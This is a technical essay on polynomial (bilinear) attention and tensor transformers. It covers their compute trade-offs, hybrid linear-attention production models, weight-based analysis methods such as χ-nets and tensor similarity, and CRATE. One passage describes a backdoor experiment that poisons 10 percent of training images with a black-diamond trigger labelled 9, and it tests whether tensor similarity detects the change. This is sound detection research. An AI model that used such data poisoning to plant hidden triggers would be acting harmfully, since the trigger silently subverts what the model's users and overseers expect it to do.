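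$$(q^{\top}k)(q'^{\top}k')=\sum_{a,b}(q_a q_b')(k_a k_b').$$

For example, if $q=(1,2)$, $q'=(3,1)$, $k=(1,1)$ and $k'=(2,0)$, the scores $q\cdot k$ and $q'\cdot k'$ are 3 and 6, and their product is 18. Multiplying each entry of $q$ by each entry of $q'$ gives the list $(3,1,6,2)$, and doing the same for the keys gives $(2,0,2,0)$. The dot product of these lists is also 18. If each query and key has $d$ entries, each list has $d^2$ entries.

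Now stack the queries, keys and values of all $n$ positions as the rows of matrices $Q$, $Q'$, $K$, $K'$ and $V$. The row-wise Khatri–Rao product $Q\circledast Q'$ is the matrix whose rows are the lists of products. If we leave the hiding of later tokens aside for a moment,

$$\big(QK^{\top}\odot Q'K'^{\top}\big)V=(Q\circledast Q')\Big((K\circledast K')^{\top}V\Big).$$

The left side builds a table of $n\times n$ attention weights. The right side first combines the keys and values into a table of $d^2\times d$ numbers, whose size does not depend on the length of the text. To hide later tokens, the model builds this second table as a running sum. At each position it adds the products of the new key entries and value entries, then applies the current query list to the sum so far. The layer is then a recurrent network, which reads the text once and uses a fixed amount of memory. This reordering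 comes from *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), which states it for any weight that is a dot product of transformed queries and keys. The paper also explains that exact softmax cannot benefit, because the lists for the exponential would have to be infinitely long.

Up to constant factors, the left side takes $n^2d$ operations and the right side $nd^3$, so the two are equal when $n=d^2$. With a head dimension of 128, a common choice, that is 16,384 tokens. (Riggs, who trained the main tensor transformers so far, also gives the figure 1,600, but this is a mistake by his own formula.) For shorter texts, building the full table takes fewer operations and gives the same result.

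The running sum has $128^2\times128$ entries, or about 2.1 million numbers per head. Softmax attention stores one key and one value for every token, 256 numbers in total, so it uses less memory until the text reaches 8,192 tokens. Higher powers need much more memory. For the fourth power and $d=128$, each list would have 268 million entries. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that attention with a polynomial of degree $p$ in the score takes time linear in the length of the text but exponential in $p$.

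Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by multiplying far fewer pairs. In *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention*, they apply two learned linear maps to each query and multiply the results entry by entry, then do the same for each key. In their speed tests, this gave lists of 256 entries instead of 16,384. They designed the method to approximate the full square, but it uses only sums and products, so a model trained with it would still be an exact polynomial, with a much smaller memory.

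### What a polynomial can't pick out

The reordering also shows a limit on what the layer can express. The table of attention weights is a product of two matrices with $d^2$ columns, so its rank is at most $d^2$, and every row is a combination of at most $d^2$ basic patterns. With softmax, the table can have rank $n$. Hiding later tokens complicates the count, but for any point in the text, the limit still applies to the weights that tokens after it give to tokens before it. With $d=128$, the limit only matters for texts longer than 16,384 tokens, which is also the length at which the reordering starts to save work.

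Softmax also concentrates its weight on a few positions, while squaring spreads it out, and this difference probably matters sooner in practice. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and a thousand irrelevant ones each have a score of 1. Softmax gives the relevant token 52 percent of the weight, while squaring gives it 64 against 1,000 for the rest, or 6 percent. With squaring, the relevant token would need a score of about 32 to get half the weight. A model can learn to push irrelevant scores towards zero, but it has to do so for many tokens at once.

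Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, tested attention weights proportional to even powers of the score. Heads concentrated on nearby tokens with the 12th power and spread their attention more evenly with the 4th. *PolySketchFormer* (2023) reports that powers of 4 and above matched the quality of softmax in models similar to GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, but these models ran out of memory on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. Squared and bilinear attention keep the power low so that compute and memory use stay manageable, which makes their attention patterns denser.

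Dense patterns also make a head harder to read. With softmax, we can often say that the head at "in" attends to "keep". In bilinear attention, the output may be a sum over hundreds of positions with moderate weights, some of them negative, so no short list of positions explains it, even though the formula for each weight is simpler. Riggs thinks the denser patterns suit board games such as chess and Othello, and expects bilinear and softmax attention to differ more than bilinear and SwiGLU layers do.

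Language models need sharp attention most when they look something up. Qin and colleagues tested models with about one billion parameters that combine polynomial attention over the whole text with attention to a window of nearby tokens. On six tests of word prediction, common sense and science questions, their model averaged 45.9 percent and a softmax Transformer 45.0, though their model had received some extra training. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, their model scored 26.3 percent and the softmax Transformer 68.8. On SWDE, a similar test with web pages, the scores were 48.0 and 68.7. A full bilinear head has much longer lists than these models, so it should do better, but nobody seems to have tested one on such tasks. Average loss can easily hide a weakness of this kind, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact lookup.

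### Riggs's comparison with softmax

Riggs ran the most direct test of a tensor transformer so far. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and recorded how much data each needed to reach an average loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. Bilinear attention slightly increased the data needed, and the full tensor transformer, which uses both bilinear components, needed about 4 percent more than the standard design.

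That is a surprisingly small penalty for removing softmax. But bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave its models about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried to correct for this by adding a stronger baseline, differential attention, which also uses extra queries and keys and reportedly needs about a third fewer training tokens than ordinary attention. It did far worse than ordinary softmax attention in his experiments, possibly because of a bug or badly chosen settings, so the comparison remained uneven.

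At the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants did much worse than softmax. This may not mean that they improve with scale, because Riggs suspects the gap comes from his starting point. He modified modded-nanoGPT, a public project whose contributors have tuned every detail to train a softmax model of that size as fast as possible. A bilinear model with equally well-tuned settings might do better at either size. With one reported run per design and no measure of how much results vary between runs, even the sign of a 4 percent difference is uncertain. Two sizes, one of them distorted by tuning, also cannot give a scaling law, the curve that would predict how larger tensor models compare with softmax.

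We also don't know how the two compare in speed. Softmax ran on highly optimised GPU code and bilinear attention did not, so Riggs assumed that both take equally long per step. Bilinear attention could be slower on short texts, where it has to compute two tables of scores, and faster on very long ones. Allowing for all this, he estimated that the tensor variant was between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax. In a later post he called tensor transformers "conservatively" 90 percent as efficient as ordinary ones. Both figures are personal judgements, and he presented no new experiment with the later one. Even if they are right for half a billion parameters, they are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

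A larger test comes from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but the most practical schemes support only additions and multiplications, so a language model has to become a polynomial before it can run on them. Zimerman and colleagues replaced softmax with

$$\mathrm{PowerSoftmax}(s)_j=\frac{s_j^{\,p}}{\sum_i s_i^{\,p}},\qquad p\ \text{even},$$

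in existing models of the Pythia family and trained them further. Their version with 1.4 billion parameters stayed close to the original on most tests. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 60.2 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, against 61.7 for the original, and 60.7 against 61.0 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. With five examples in the prompt, its LAMBADA score fell to 48.7 percent, against 56.8 for the original.

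These results show that powers can replace exponentials in a fairly large model, but they are weaker evidence for bilinear attention, because PowerSoftmax keeps the division. Zimerman and colleagues failed to train a 32-layer model with an earlier kind of attention that did not normalise its weights, and suspect that the missing normalisation was the reason. Their final model also becomes a polynomial only by approximation. They replace each remaining division with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range of inputs, and train the model to stay within that range. This is good enough for encryption, but it loses the appeal of polynomials for interpretability, because the approximation no longer describes the trained model on inputs outside the range.

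### Normalisation

Normalisation also breaks the polynomial form. RMSNorm, the version in most current models, divides a vector by the root mean square $r$ of its entries, which requires a square root and a division.

In front of a bilinear feed-forward layer the square root disappears. Both linear maps receive $x/r$ instead of $x$, so if the layer has no constant terms, its output is

$$D\Big(\frac{Lx}{r}\odot\frac{Rx}{r}\Big)=\frac{\mathrm{Bilinear}(x)}{r^2},$$

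and $r^2$ is just the mean of the squared entries. *Flash normalization* (2024) uses this fact to save multiplications. The residual stream after the layer is $x+\mathrm{Bilinear}(x)/r^2$, which is the polynomial $r^2x+\mathrm{Bilinear}(x)$ divided by $r^2$. The next RMSNorm removes any positive factor common to the whole vector, so one can drop the denominator and continue with the polynomial. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $r^2$ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this very slightly inexact.)

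In bilinear attention the cancellation is incomplete. Each term contains three vectors from position $j$, so it carries a factor of $1/r_j^3$, which still involves a square root and varies by position. Riggs nevertheless counts RMSNorm as compatible with a tensor network. He does not say the same of the step that rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking dot products. By his own account, a small part of these models was therefore not a tensor network, so the 4 percent penalty applies to a design slightly different from the one people hope to analyze exactly.

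Dividing the attention weights by their sum is the least suitable way to normalise them. With squared attention, the result is at least a ratio of two polynomials, but each weight depends on all the other positions, as it did with softmax. In bilinear attention, positive and negative weights can cancel, and dividing by a sum close to zero makes the output very large. Sums of even powers can also come close to zero, so Zimerman and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

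Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues left out nearly all normalisation to keep their language model analysable. The model has two bilinear attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Just before the output matrix, it divides all vectors in the text by one number, the root mean square of the vector at the first position. This rescales all the scores for the next token equally, which makes the final probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which token is most likely. Apart from this division, the model is an exact polynomial of degree 25. It is about 170 times smaller than Riggs's models, and it is not yet known whether a deep tensor transformer would train stably with so little normalisation.

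### Production models without softmax in most layers

Commercial developers have meanwhile removed softmax from most attention layers for a different reason, to reduce the computing resources needed for long texts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. The other 24 use softmax over the whole text. GLM-5.3-Flash is a similar hybrid. Kimi (2026) reported that, at launch, K3 did better than all the other models in the developer's own comparison except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

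*What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the teams behind Kimi, Qwen and OLMo Hybrid all independently arrived at a ratio of about three linear layers to one softmax layer. In Moonshot's tests on a smaller predecessor, a model with only softmax attention had a perplexity of 5.77 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Perplexity was 5.65 with three linear layers for every softmax layer and 5.70 with seven. The best mixture thus predicted text slightly better than softmax alone, with a loss about 0.02 lower.

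So a strong language model does not need softmax in most of its attention layers. That removes one reason for thinking that polynomial attention must be hopelessly weak, but linear attention is not the same as polynomial attention. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a memory matrix $W$ and updates it at each token with the rule

$$W_i=W_{i-1}D_i+\beta_i\,\big(v_i-W_{i-1}D_i\,k_i\big)\,k_i^{\top}.$$

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the diagonal matrix $D_i$ makes some parts of the memory fade faster than others. The layer then reads the faded memory's value for the new key $k_i$ and moves it towards the new value $v_i$, with strength $\beta_i$. Every update multiplies the old memory by quantities that depend on the current token. After a thousand tokens the memory contains products of up to a thousand such factors, so even if the gates $D_i$ and $\beta_i$ were polynomials, the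 degree would grow with the length of the text, and no single tensor could describe the layer for all texts.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove a similar result for Mamba, another recurrent design with gates. On a text of $L$ tokens, a simplified Mamba layer is a polynomial of degree at least $L+3$, while plain linear attention has degree 3. They count this as an advantage because the layer can express more. They found that versions of Mamba with polynomial gates performed about as well as the original on language and vision tasks, so gates need not use exponentials. A design that relies on gates still loses the fixed degree that makes bilinear attention easy to analyse, but it needs much less memory. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in K3's linear layers keeps one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. This is 128 times smaller than the running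 sum of a bilinear head of the same dimension.

The remaining softmax layers are a bigger obstacle. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping them, which is that purely linear models may lose some ability to retrieve exact information from far back in the text. Qin and colleagues measured this weakness in their polynomial models. A tensor transformer would have to do without these layers too, or a quarter of its attention would remain opaque. Developers have no reason to make these layers easier to remove. In K3.1 Pro (November 2026), Moonshot kept all 69 linear layers and changed the other 24 so that each query attends to at most 2,048 positions chosen by a learned selector. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it adds an abrupt choice between positions that a polynomial can't reproduce.

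## Analysing a whole polynomial network from its weights

Apart from any normalisation, a tensor transformer is one large polynomial, so a single set of coefficients describes its next-token scores for every text. Nobody can write out these coefficients for a model of useful size, but researchers can calculate some of their properties by working through the weights one layer at a time.

### Why the formula outgrows the weights

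Suppose one layer computes $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and the next layer squares the result:

$$(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2=x_1^4-2x_1^2x_2^2+x_2^4.$$

The degree is now 4, because the second layer multiplies two factors that each have degree 2. Degrees multiply in any stack of polynomial layers. One block of bilinear attention and a bilinear feed-forward layer has degree 10, so two blocks have degree 100, and twelve blocks, the depth of GPT-2 small, have degree one trillion. The polynomial also contains lower-degree terms, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the earlier terms in place.

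The tensor for a polynomial of degree $n$ has one index for the output and $n$ indices for the inputs. The small attention-only model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained has degree 25 and a width of 256. Even if all 25 factors came from the same position in the text, its tensor would have $256^{25}$ (about $10^{60}$) entries for each output, while the model's two attention layers together have fewer than 800,000 weights.

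So few weights are enough because the polynomial is repetitive. In a stack of three bilinear layers, the top layer multiplies two copies of the second layer's output, and each of those copies multiplies two copies of the first layer's output. Drawn in full, this is a tree with one copy of the third layer, two of the second and four of the first. Because all copies of a layer are identical, a calculation that follows the tree from one end to the other can handle each layer in one step, even though the number of copies doubles with each layer down.

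### Finding the directions that affect the output

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, used this repetition to analyse stacks of bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets. They add a constant input to the layers, so a stack of $L$ layers can produce terms of every degree up to $2^L$.

The eigenvectors of a single layer show which inputs affect that layer's output, but not whether the output matters later. A hidden value can be large and still have no effect if the next layer multiplies it by zero. Dooms and colleagues developed an algorithm that ranks the directions between each pair of layers by their effect on the final output. Its three steps are orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

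The first step works upwards from the input, one layer at a time. It arranges each layer's coefficients in a matrix with one row per output, then factors this matrix into a product $RQ$, where $Q$ has perpendicular rows of length one. The layer keeps $Q$, and the next layer absorbs $R$ once for each of the two copies of its input that it multiplies together. The network still computes the same function, but all differences in scale have moved up into the final output matrix $U$.

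The second step works downwards from the output, starting with $G_{L+1}=U^{\top}U$. This is a Gram matrix, a table of dot products between the columns of $U$. For any direction $v$ in the last hidden vector, $v^{\top}G_{L+1}v$ is the squared length of the output that $v$ produces. If $U=(3,0)$, for example, the Gram matrix has a 9 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, which shows that the second hidden value has no effect. The Gram matrix for the next level down is

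$$(G_i)_{jj'}=\sum_{k,l,l'}F_{ljk}\,(G_{i+1})_{ll'}\,F_{l'j'k},$$

where $F$ is the symmetrised tensor of layer $i$ after the first step, $l$ and $l'$ run over its outputs, and the other indices run over its two inputs. The matrix $G_i$ therefore measures how strongly each direction affects the final output through all the layers above it. The sum over $k$ covers the other copy of the input. It needs no further weighting, because the first step has already standardised everything below that copy.

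The last step removes directions with small eigenvalues. Dooms and colleagues prove that the relative error in the coefficients of the full polynomial stays below $\epsilon$ if this removes at most a fraction $\epsilon^2/(2^{L+1}-1)$ of the squared size of each Gram matrix, where $L$ is the number of layers. The denominator is 15 for three layers and more than eight billion for 32, so very little can be removed from a deep network under this guarantee, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound. The guarantee also covers only the coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

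They tested the method on a three-layer network of width 256 that classifies the digits in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The network was about 85 percent accurate, and removing 70 percent of its hidden directions did not reduce its accuracy. The four levels between layers effectively used between 2 and 13 directions each, measured by the spread of the eigenvalues. A standard decomposition of each layer on its own gave between 83 and 229, so it missed most of this structure.

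The levels are simple because the first two layers mostly multiply their inputs by the constant, which is a linear operation. These products make up about 90 percent of the size of the layers' tensors. The network first adds up simple image patterns, such as edges and rough digit shapes, and multiplies patterns by each other mainly in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like typical digits.

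This is a discovery about how the layers work together, but it also makes the example easy, because a network whose first two layers are nearly linear is close to a single bilinear layer, which researchers could already analyse. The two extra layers had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Explanations of individual predictions were also less tidy than the pictures of digits. For an image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution favoured 9, and only many small negative contributions brought the score for 9 slightly below the score for 3.

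In the paper's results, χ-nets were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks, although the abstract describes their accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks. The gap was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points for networks with one to four layers. With four layers, the ReLU network reached 88.0 percent and the χ-net 86.5 percent. More passes through the data also helped ReLU networks but did not always help χ-nets.

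The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the width but linearly with the number of layers. For wide models, memory is a tighter limit than running time, because the method builds each layer's three-index tensor in full. Dooms and colleagues did not apply the method to attention or to language models.

### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

The same layer-by-layer method can also compare two networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' full tensors:

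$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle\,\langle B,B\rangle}}.$$

The inner product $\langle A,B\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, like the dot product of two vectors. Scores range from −1, for opposite tensors, to 1.

Before comparing tensors, one has to remove differences that do not affect the function. The function $x_1^2-x_2^2$ can come from a layer with one hidden value, $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, or from a layer with two hidden values that squares each input and subtracts. The corresponding matrices are

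$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their inner product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and $\sqrt2$, so the score is 0.71, even though the functions are identical. Symmetrising the first matrix turns it into the second, and the score becomes 1. If we compare $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with $x_1^2$ alone, the inner product of the symmetric matrices is 1 and their lengths are $\sqrt2$ and 1, so the score is again 0.71, this time because the functions differ.

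Symmetrising the tensor of a degree-$n$ polynomial means averaging it over every order of its $n$ input indices. Each polynomial then has exactly one symmetric tensor. The cosine between two tensors equals 1 only when they are positive multiples of each other, so two networks score 1 exactly when they compute the same function up to a positive scale factor.

For a stack of bilinear layers, one can find the inner product without building either full tensor. The calculation starts with $G_0$ as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and moves up one layer at a time:

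$$G_i=D_A\Big[(L_AG_{i-1}L_B^{\top})\odot(R_AG_{i-1}R_B^{\top})+(L_AG_{i-1}R_B^{\top})\odot(R_AG_{i-1}L_B^{\top})\Big]D_B^{\top}.$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are the matrices of layer $i$ in each network. The second product, which pairs one network's $L$ with the other's $R$, accounts for symmetrisation. The trace of the last $G$ is the inner product, up to a constant factor that cancels in the score. Every step uses ordinary matrices, so the calculation needs far less memory than the algorithm for finding directions.

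However, the recursion symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole tensor would mean writing it out, which is impossible for a deep network. A score of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function, but networks that compute the same function can score less than 1. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and then squares it, while another computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and then multiplies them. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$. But the matrix for $x_1x_2$ has only off-diagonal entries and the matrices for the squares have only diagonal ones, so the inner products between the first layers are zero and the final score is 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to networks with the same layered structure.

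Running two polynomial networks on a few random vectors would be enough to test whether they are exactly equal, rounding errors aside, because two different polynomials almost never agree at a randomly chosen point. This test requires neither tensor similarity nor access to the weights. The cosine is more useful for measuring how much two networks differ and which outputs the difference affects.

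### Average behaviour on Gaussian inputs

A second version of the measure compares what two networks do on average when every input is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. For two purely quadratic functions $f$ and $g$ with symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]=2\langle A,B\rangle+\mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

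where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $x_1^2$ this gives $2\cdot1+0\cdot1=2$. The averages of the squared functions are 4 and 3, so the score is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58. It is lower than the 0.71 from symmetrisation alone because the traces also register a difference in averages: $x_1^2$ has an average of 1, while $x_1^2-x_2^2$ has an average of 0.

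Higher degrees need more terms of this kind. For a single layer the result is exact, so one can calculate the average over infinitely many inputs without running the network. For deeper networks, the recursion only approximates this average, though the researchers describe the approximation as very tight.

With an ordinary trained network, one would have to estimate such an average by sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, describes a way to use a ReLU network's weights to estimate its average output on Gaussian inputs. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of width 256, the estimates were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. But the method tracks small departures from a bell curve inside the network, and training can make more complicated departures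 important. The polynomial method also works on trained networks, but it requires a different architecture.

### Four experiments

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used tensor similarity to compare versions of the same model saved at different points in training. Three of the four experiments used a single bilinear layer.

In the first, a network learned the SVHN digits 0 to 4, then 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 one at a time. The researchers then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the training data so that the network forgot it, and added 9 back. They also calculated the similarity for each digit separately, using only the part of the tensor that produces that digit's score. For the digit 9, the versions of the network from before it was added closely resembled the version that had forgotten it, and all of these had a similarity near zero to the versions trained with 9. This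 pattern was much less clear when the researchers compared the networks' outputs or directly compared their weight matrices.

They then trained a second network from a different random start and subtracted the tensor it had before learning the digit 9 from the tensor it had afterwards. The first network's similarity to this difference dropped when it forgot 9 and rose when it relearned the digit. Comparing weights directly is unreliable across separately trained networks, because the same function can be spread over the hidden values in many ways.

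In the second experiment, the network received two numbers below 113 and had to output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. It had 64 hidden values and trained on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these, but only much later did its accuracy on the remaining pairs rise from chance to perfect, a delay researchers call grokking. Networks often solve this task by treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles, and they can use several circles with different frequencies. The similarity scores divided training into three periods: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept changing after its accuracy was perfect, and that the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

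The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a rare trigger, by adding a small black diamond to 10 percent of the training images and labelling those images 9. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 percent. The researchers measured how clearly each method separated the versions from before and after the attack by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within each group.

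| What the method compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices directly | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The full tensors showed the change more clearly than anything else available to someone who knows neither the trigger nor its target. But an inspector needs a clean earlier version for comparison, and any further training changes a network somewhat. A control network trained further on clean images would show how much of the 0.24 is due to the backdoor. Getting the score of 0.43 also requires knowing to look at the digit 9, though an inspector can calculate which outputs changed most, in this case mostly 9 and to some extent 4. These numbers don't show that the trigger is a black diamond.

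The fourth experiment used the two-layer attention model, which trained on about four billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. The researchers saved 101 versions of the model and measured how well each had learned common short sequences of tokens. This measure kept changing for most of training. Tensor similarity also divided training into several periods, while the other methods mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers did not examine what the model had learned at each transition, so the experiment shows that the calculation works on a small language model, but not that the periods are meaningful.

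One of the other methods compared outputs on sampled Gaussian inputs, so one would expect it to agree with tensor similarity. They may disagree because averages of high-degree polynomials depend on very rare inputs. For a single input $x$, the average of $(x^{25})^2$ comes mostly from values close to 7 or −7, and a Gaussian variable gets that far from zero only a few times in a trillion draws. A sample would miss these values, which an exact formula includes. The approximation in deeper networks could also contribute to the disagreement.

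### Real text is not Gaussian

At each position, a language model's input is one of a fixed list of embedding vectors, 4,096 of them in the Pile model, and real text uses only a tiny fraction of their possible combinations. The inputs are therefore far from independent random numbers, and two models could behave almost identically on text and still have a low similarity.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a toy task to test how much the input distribution matters. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions, including one with correlated inputs. It fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10. The last position was then almost never the right answer, so many weights hardly affected the outputs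 but still counted in the tensor. Language models may resemble this exception more closely, because so many combinations of tokens never occur.

One reader raised this concern about language models, suggesting that differences on random strings would contribute disproportionately to the score. One of the researchers replied that including such strings is an advantage. That is reasonable for finding backdoors, since a trigger can be a string that nobody would normally write, but including them is a drawback when checking whether two models treat ordinary English the same way. The formula also allows the inputs to be weighted differently, for example by the correlations in a dataset, but this would bring data back into a method designed to work without it.

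### From comparison to explanation

Tensor similarity can show that a network changed and which outputs changed most, but not what the new computation is. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees, but the number of terms grew exponentially. Riggs, who co-supervised the work on tensor similarity, agrees that reading the polynomial term by term would fail on tensor transformers, but says efficient algorithms can work with the layers directly, without writing out the terms.

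This answers the objection for quantities that a recursion can calculate, such as similarities and the most important directions between layers. It is less convincing for explanations, which have to identify the interactions that produce a behaviour. If a behaviour depends on thousands of small terms, adding them up efficiently does not make them easier to understand. One could simplify during the calculation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that alternate between an exact step and a step that simplifies the result, which prevents exponential growth. It is an open question how much one can remove before the simplified version no longer describes the model.

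Splitting a tensor into simple parts is also much harder than splitting a matrix. The most natural approach is to write the tensor as a sum of as few products of vectors as possible. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large tensors. If one fixes the number of terms in advance, a best approximation may not exist. Dooms and colleagues avoid these problems by using perpendicular directions, but a network's features need not be perpendicular.

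Riggs has started with models whose correct explanation is known in advance. He made up a toy language from simple rules and trained a tensor transformer with two attention layers on text generated from it. In this language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70 percent of the time, by "helps" 20 percent and by "finds" 10 percent. Other rules connect words at a distance. If "beach" occurs up to eight words before "big", the word after "big" is "at", and if "garden" is followed later by "old", the word after "old" is "and".

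Riggs could see the word-pair rules in the product of the embedding and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues had already read similar tables from ordinary attention-only models. In Riggs's table of query–key scores, two of the four long-distance rules appeared as positive entries. The other two appeared as negative entries, but the value that the head copies also has a negative effect, so the two signs cancel. One has to multiply both parts to read these rules correctly, because the negative scores alone seem to suggest that the model suppresses those words. This is easy when one knows which rule to look for, but it would be harder in a model trained on real text.

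Riggs wrote in 2026 that he still found a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very hard to reverse-engineer, even with tensor networks. He could not interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so he could not yet present such models as a safe alternative. In *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026), he gives tensor networks a 40 percent chance of fully solving interpretability. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has satisfactory definitions of a feature, a circuit or a simple explanation. Tensor networks let researchers calculate almost any quantity they can define.

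*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion more formally. If an explanation describes every component correctly, the combined descriptions correctly explain the whole network, so researchers can check faithfulness one component at a time. An explanation's complexity has no universal measure because it depends on who has to understand it, so the paper instead proposes measuring the steps that lead from the network's structure to the explanation. Researchers can calculate this, but a short derivation can still lead to an explanation that people find hard to follow.

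## Deriving the layers from a stated objective or a local rule

Tensor transformers keep the Transformer's layout but change its operations so that algebra can handle them. Another approach is to state what a layer should do and derive its equations from that. CRATE starts from a formula that measures how compactly a set of vectors is arranged, and each layer is an approximate step towards improving that measure. Dragon Hatchling starts from a rule by which neurons strengthen the connections between them. Both networks contain ReLU and other operations that no polynomial can express, so nobody can analyse them exactly from their weights, and their claim to transparency rests mainly on how they were derived.

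### The objective behind CRATE

Yaodong Yu and co-workers introduced CRATE, the "coding rate transformer", for images in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They assume that a good network moves token vectors into a few low-dimensional subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and leaves few non-zero entries in each vector. Let the columns of $Z$ be the vectors of $N$ tokens, each with $d$ entries, and let the $p$ columns of $U_k$ span the $k$-th subspace. CRATE's objective is to maximise the sparse rate reduction,

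$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0,\qquad R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^{\top}Z\Big).$$

The coding rate $R(Z)$ estimates how many bits it takes to record the vectors with precision $\epsilon$, and it grows as the vectors spread out in more directions. The second term, $R^c$, is the sum of the coding rates of the vectors' projections onto each subspace, so it is small when the vectors are compact within the subspaces. The last term is a constant $\lambda$ times the number of non-zero entries.

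For example, suppose two tokens lie in a plane whose subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, and the scale factors are one. If the tokens are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then $R$ and $R^c$ are both 0.69 and two entries are non-zero, so the objective equals $-2\lambda$. If both tokens are at $(0.71,0.71)$, then $R$ is 0.55, $R^c$ is 0.69 and four entries are non-zero, so the objective equals $-0.14-4\lambda$. The first arrangement scores higher because each token lies on its own axis.

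### One step of optimisation becomes one layer

A CRATE layer has two parts. The first should lower $R^c$ by moving the vectors a small distance against its gradient, the direction of steepest increase:

$$\nabla R^c=\gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z\,\big(I+\gamma\,(U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\big)^{-1},\qquad \gamma=\frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

The inverse is expensive, so the derivation replaces it with the first two terms of a series, $I-\gamma(U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)$. The second of these contains the dot product of every token's projection with every other's, which is just what attention scores are. Dropping the first term and passing the dot products through softmax gives the update

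$$Z+\alpha\gamma^2\sum_k U_kU_k^{\top}Z\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^{\top}Z)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}Z)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is an attention layer in which one matrix, $U_k$, supplies the queries, keys, values and output of head $k$. A CRATE head uses a single subspace to decide both where it attends and what it copies, so there is less to interpret than in an ordinary head. It is also more restrictive. At the token "in", a head can attend strongly to "keep" only if the two tokens have similar projections, whereas an ordinary head can learn to match tokens that have nothing in common.

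The second part of the layer performs sparse coding. It looks for a list $A$ of mostly zero coefficients such that $DA$ is close to $Z$, where the columns of $D$ form a learned dictionary of directions. A standard method, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, repeats the step

$$A\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;A+\eta D^{\top}(Z-DA)-\eta\lambda\big).$$

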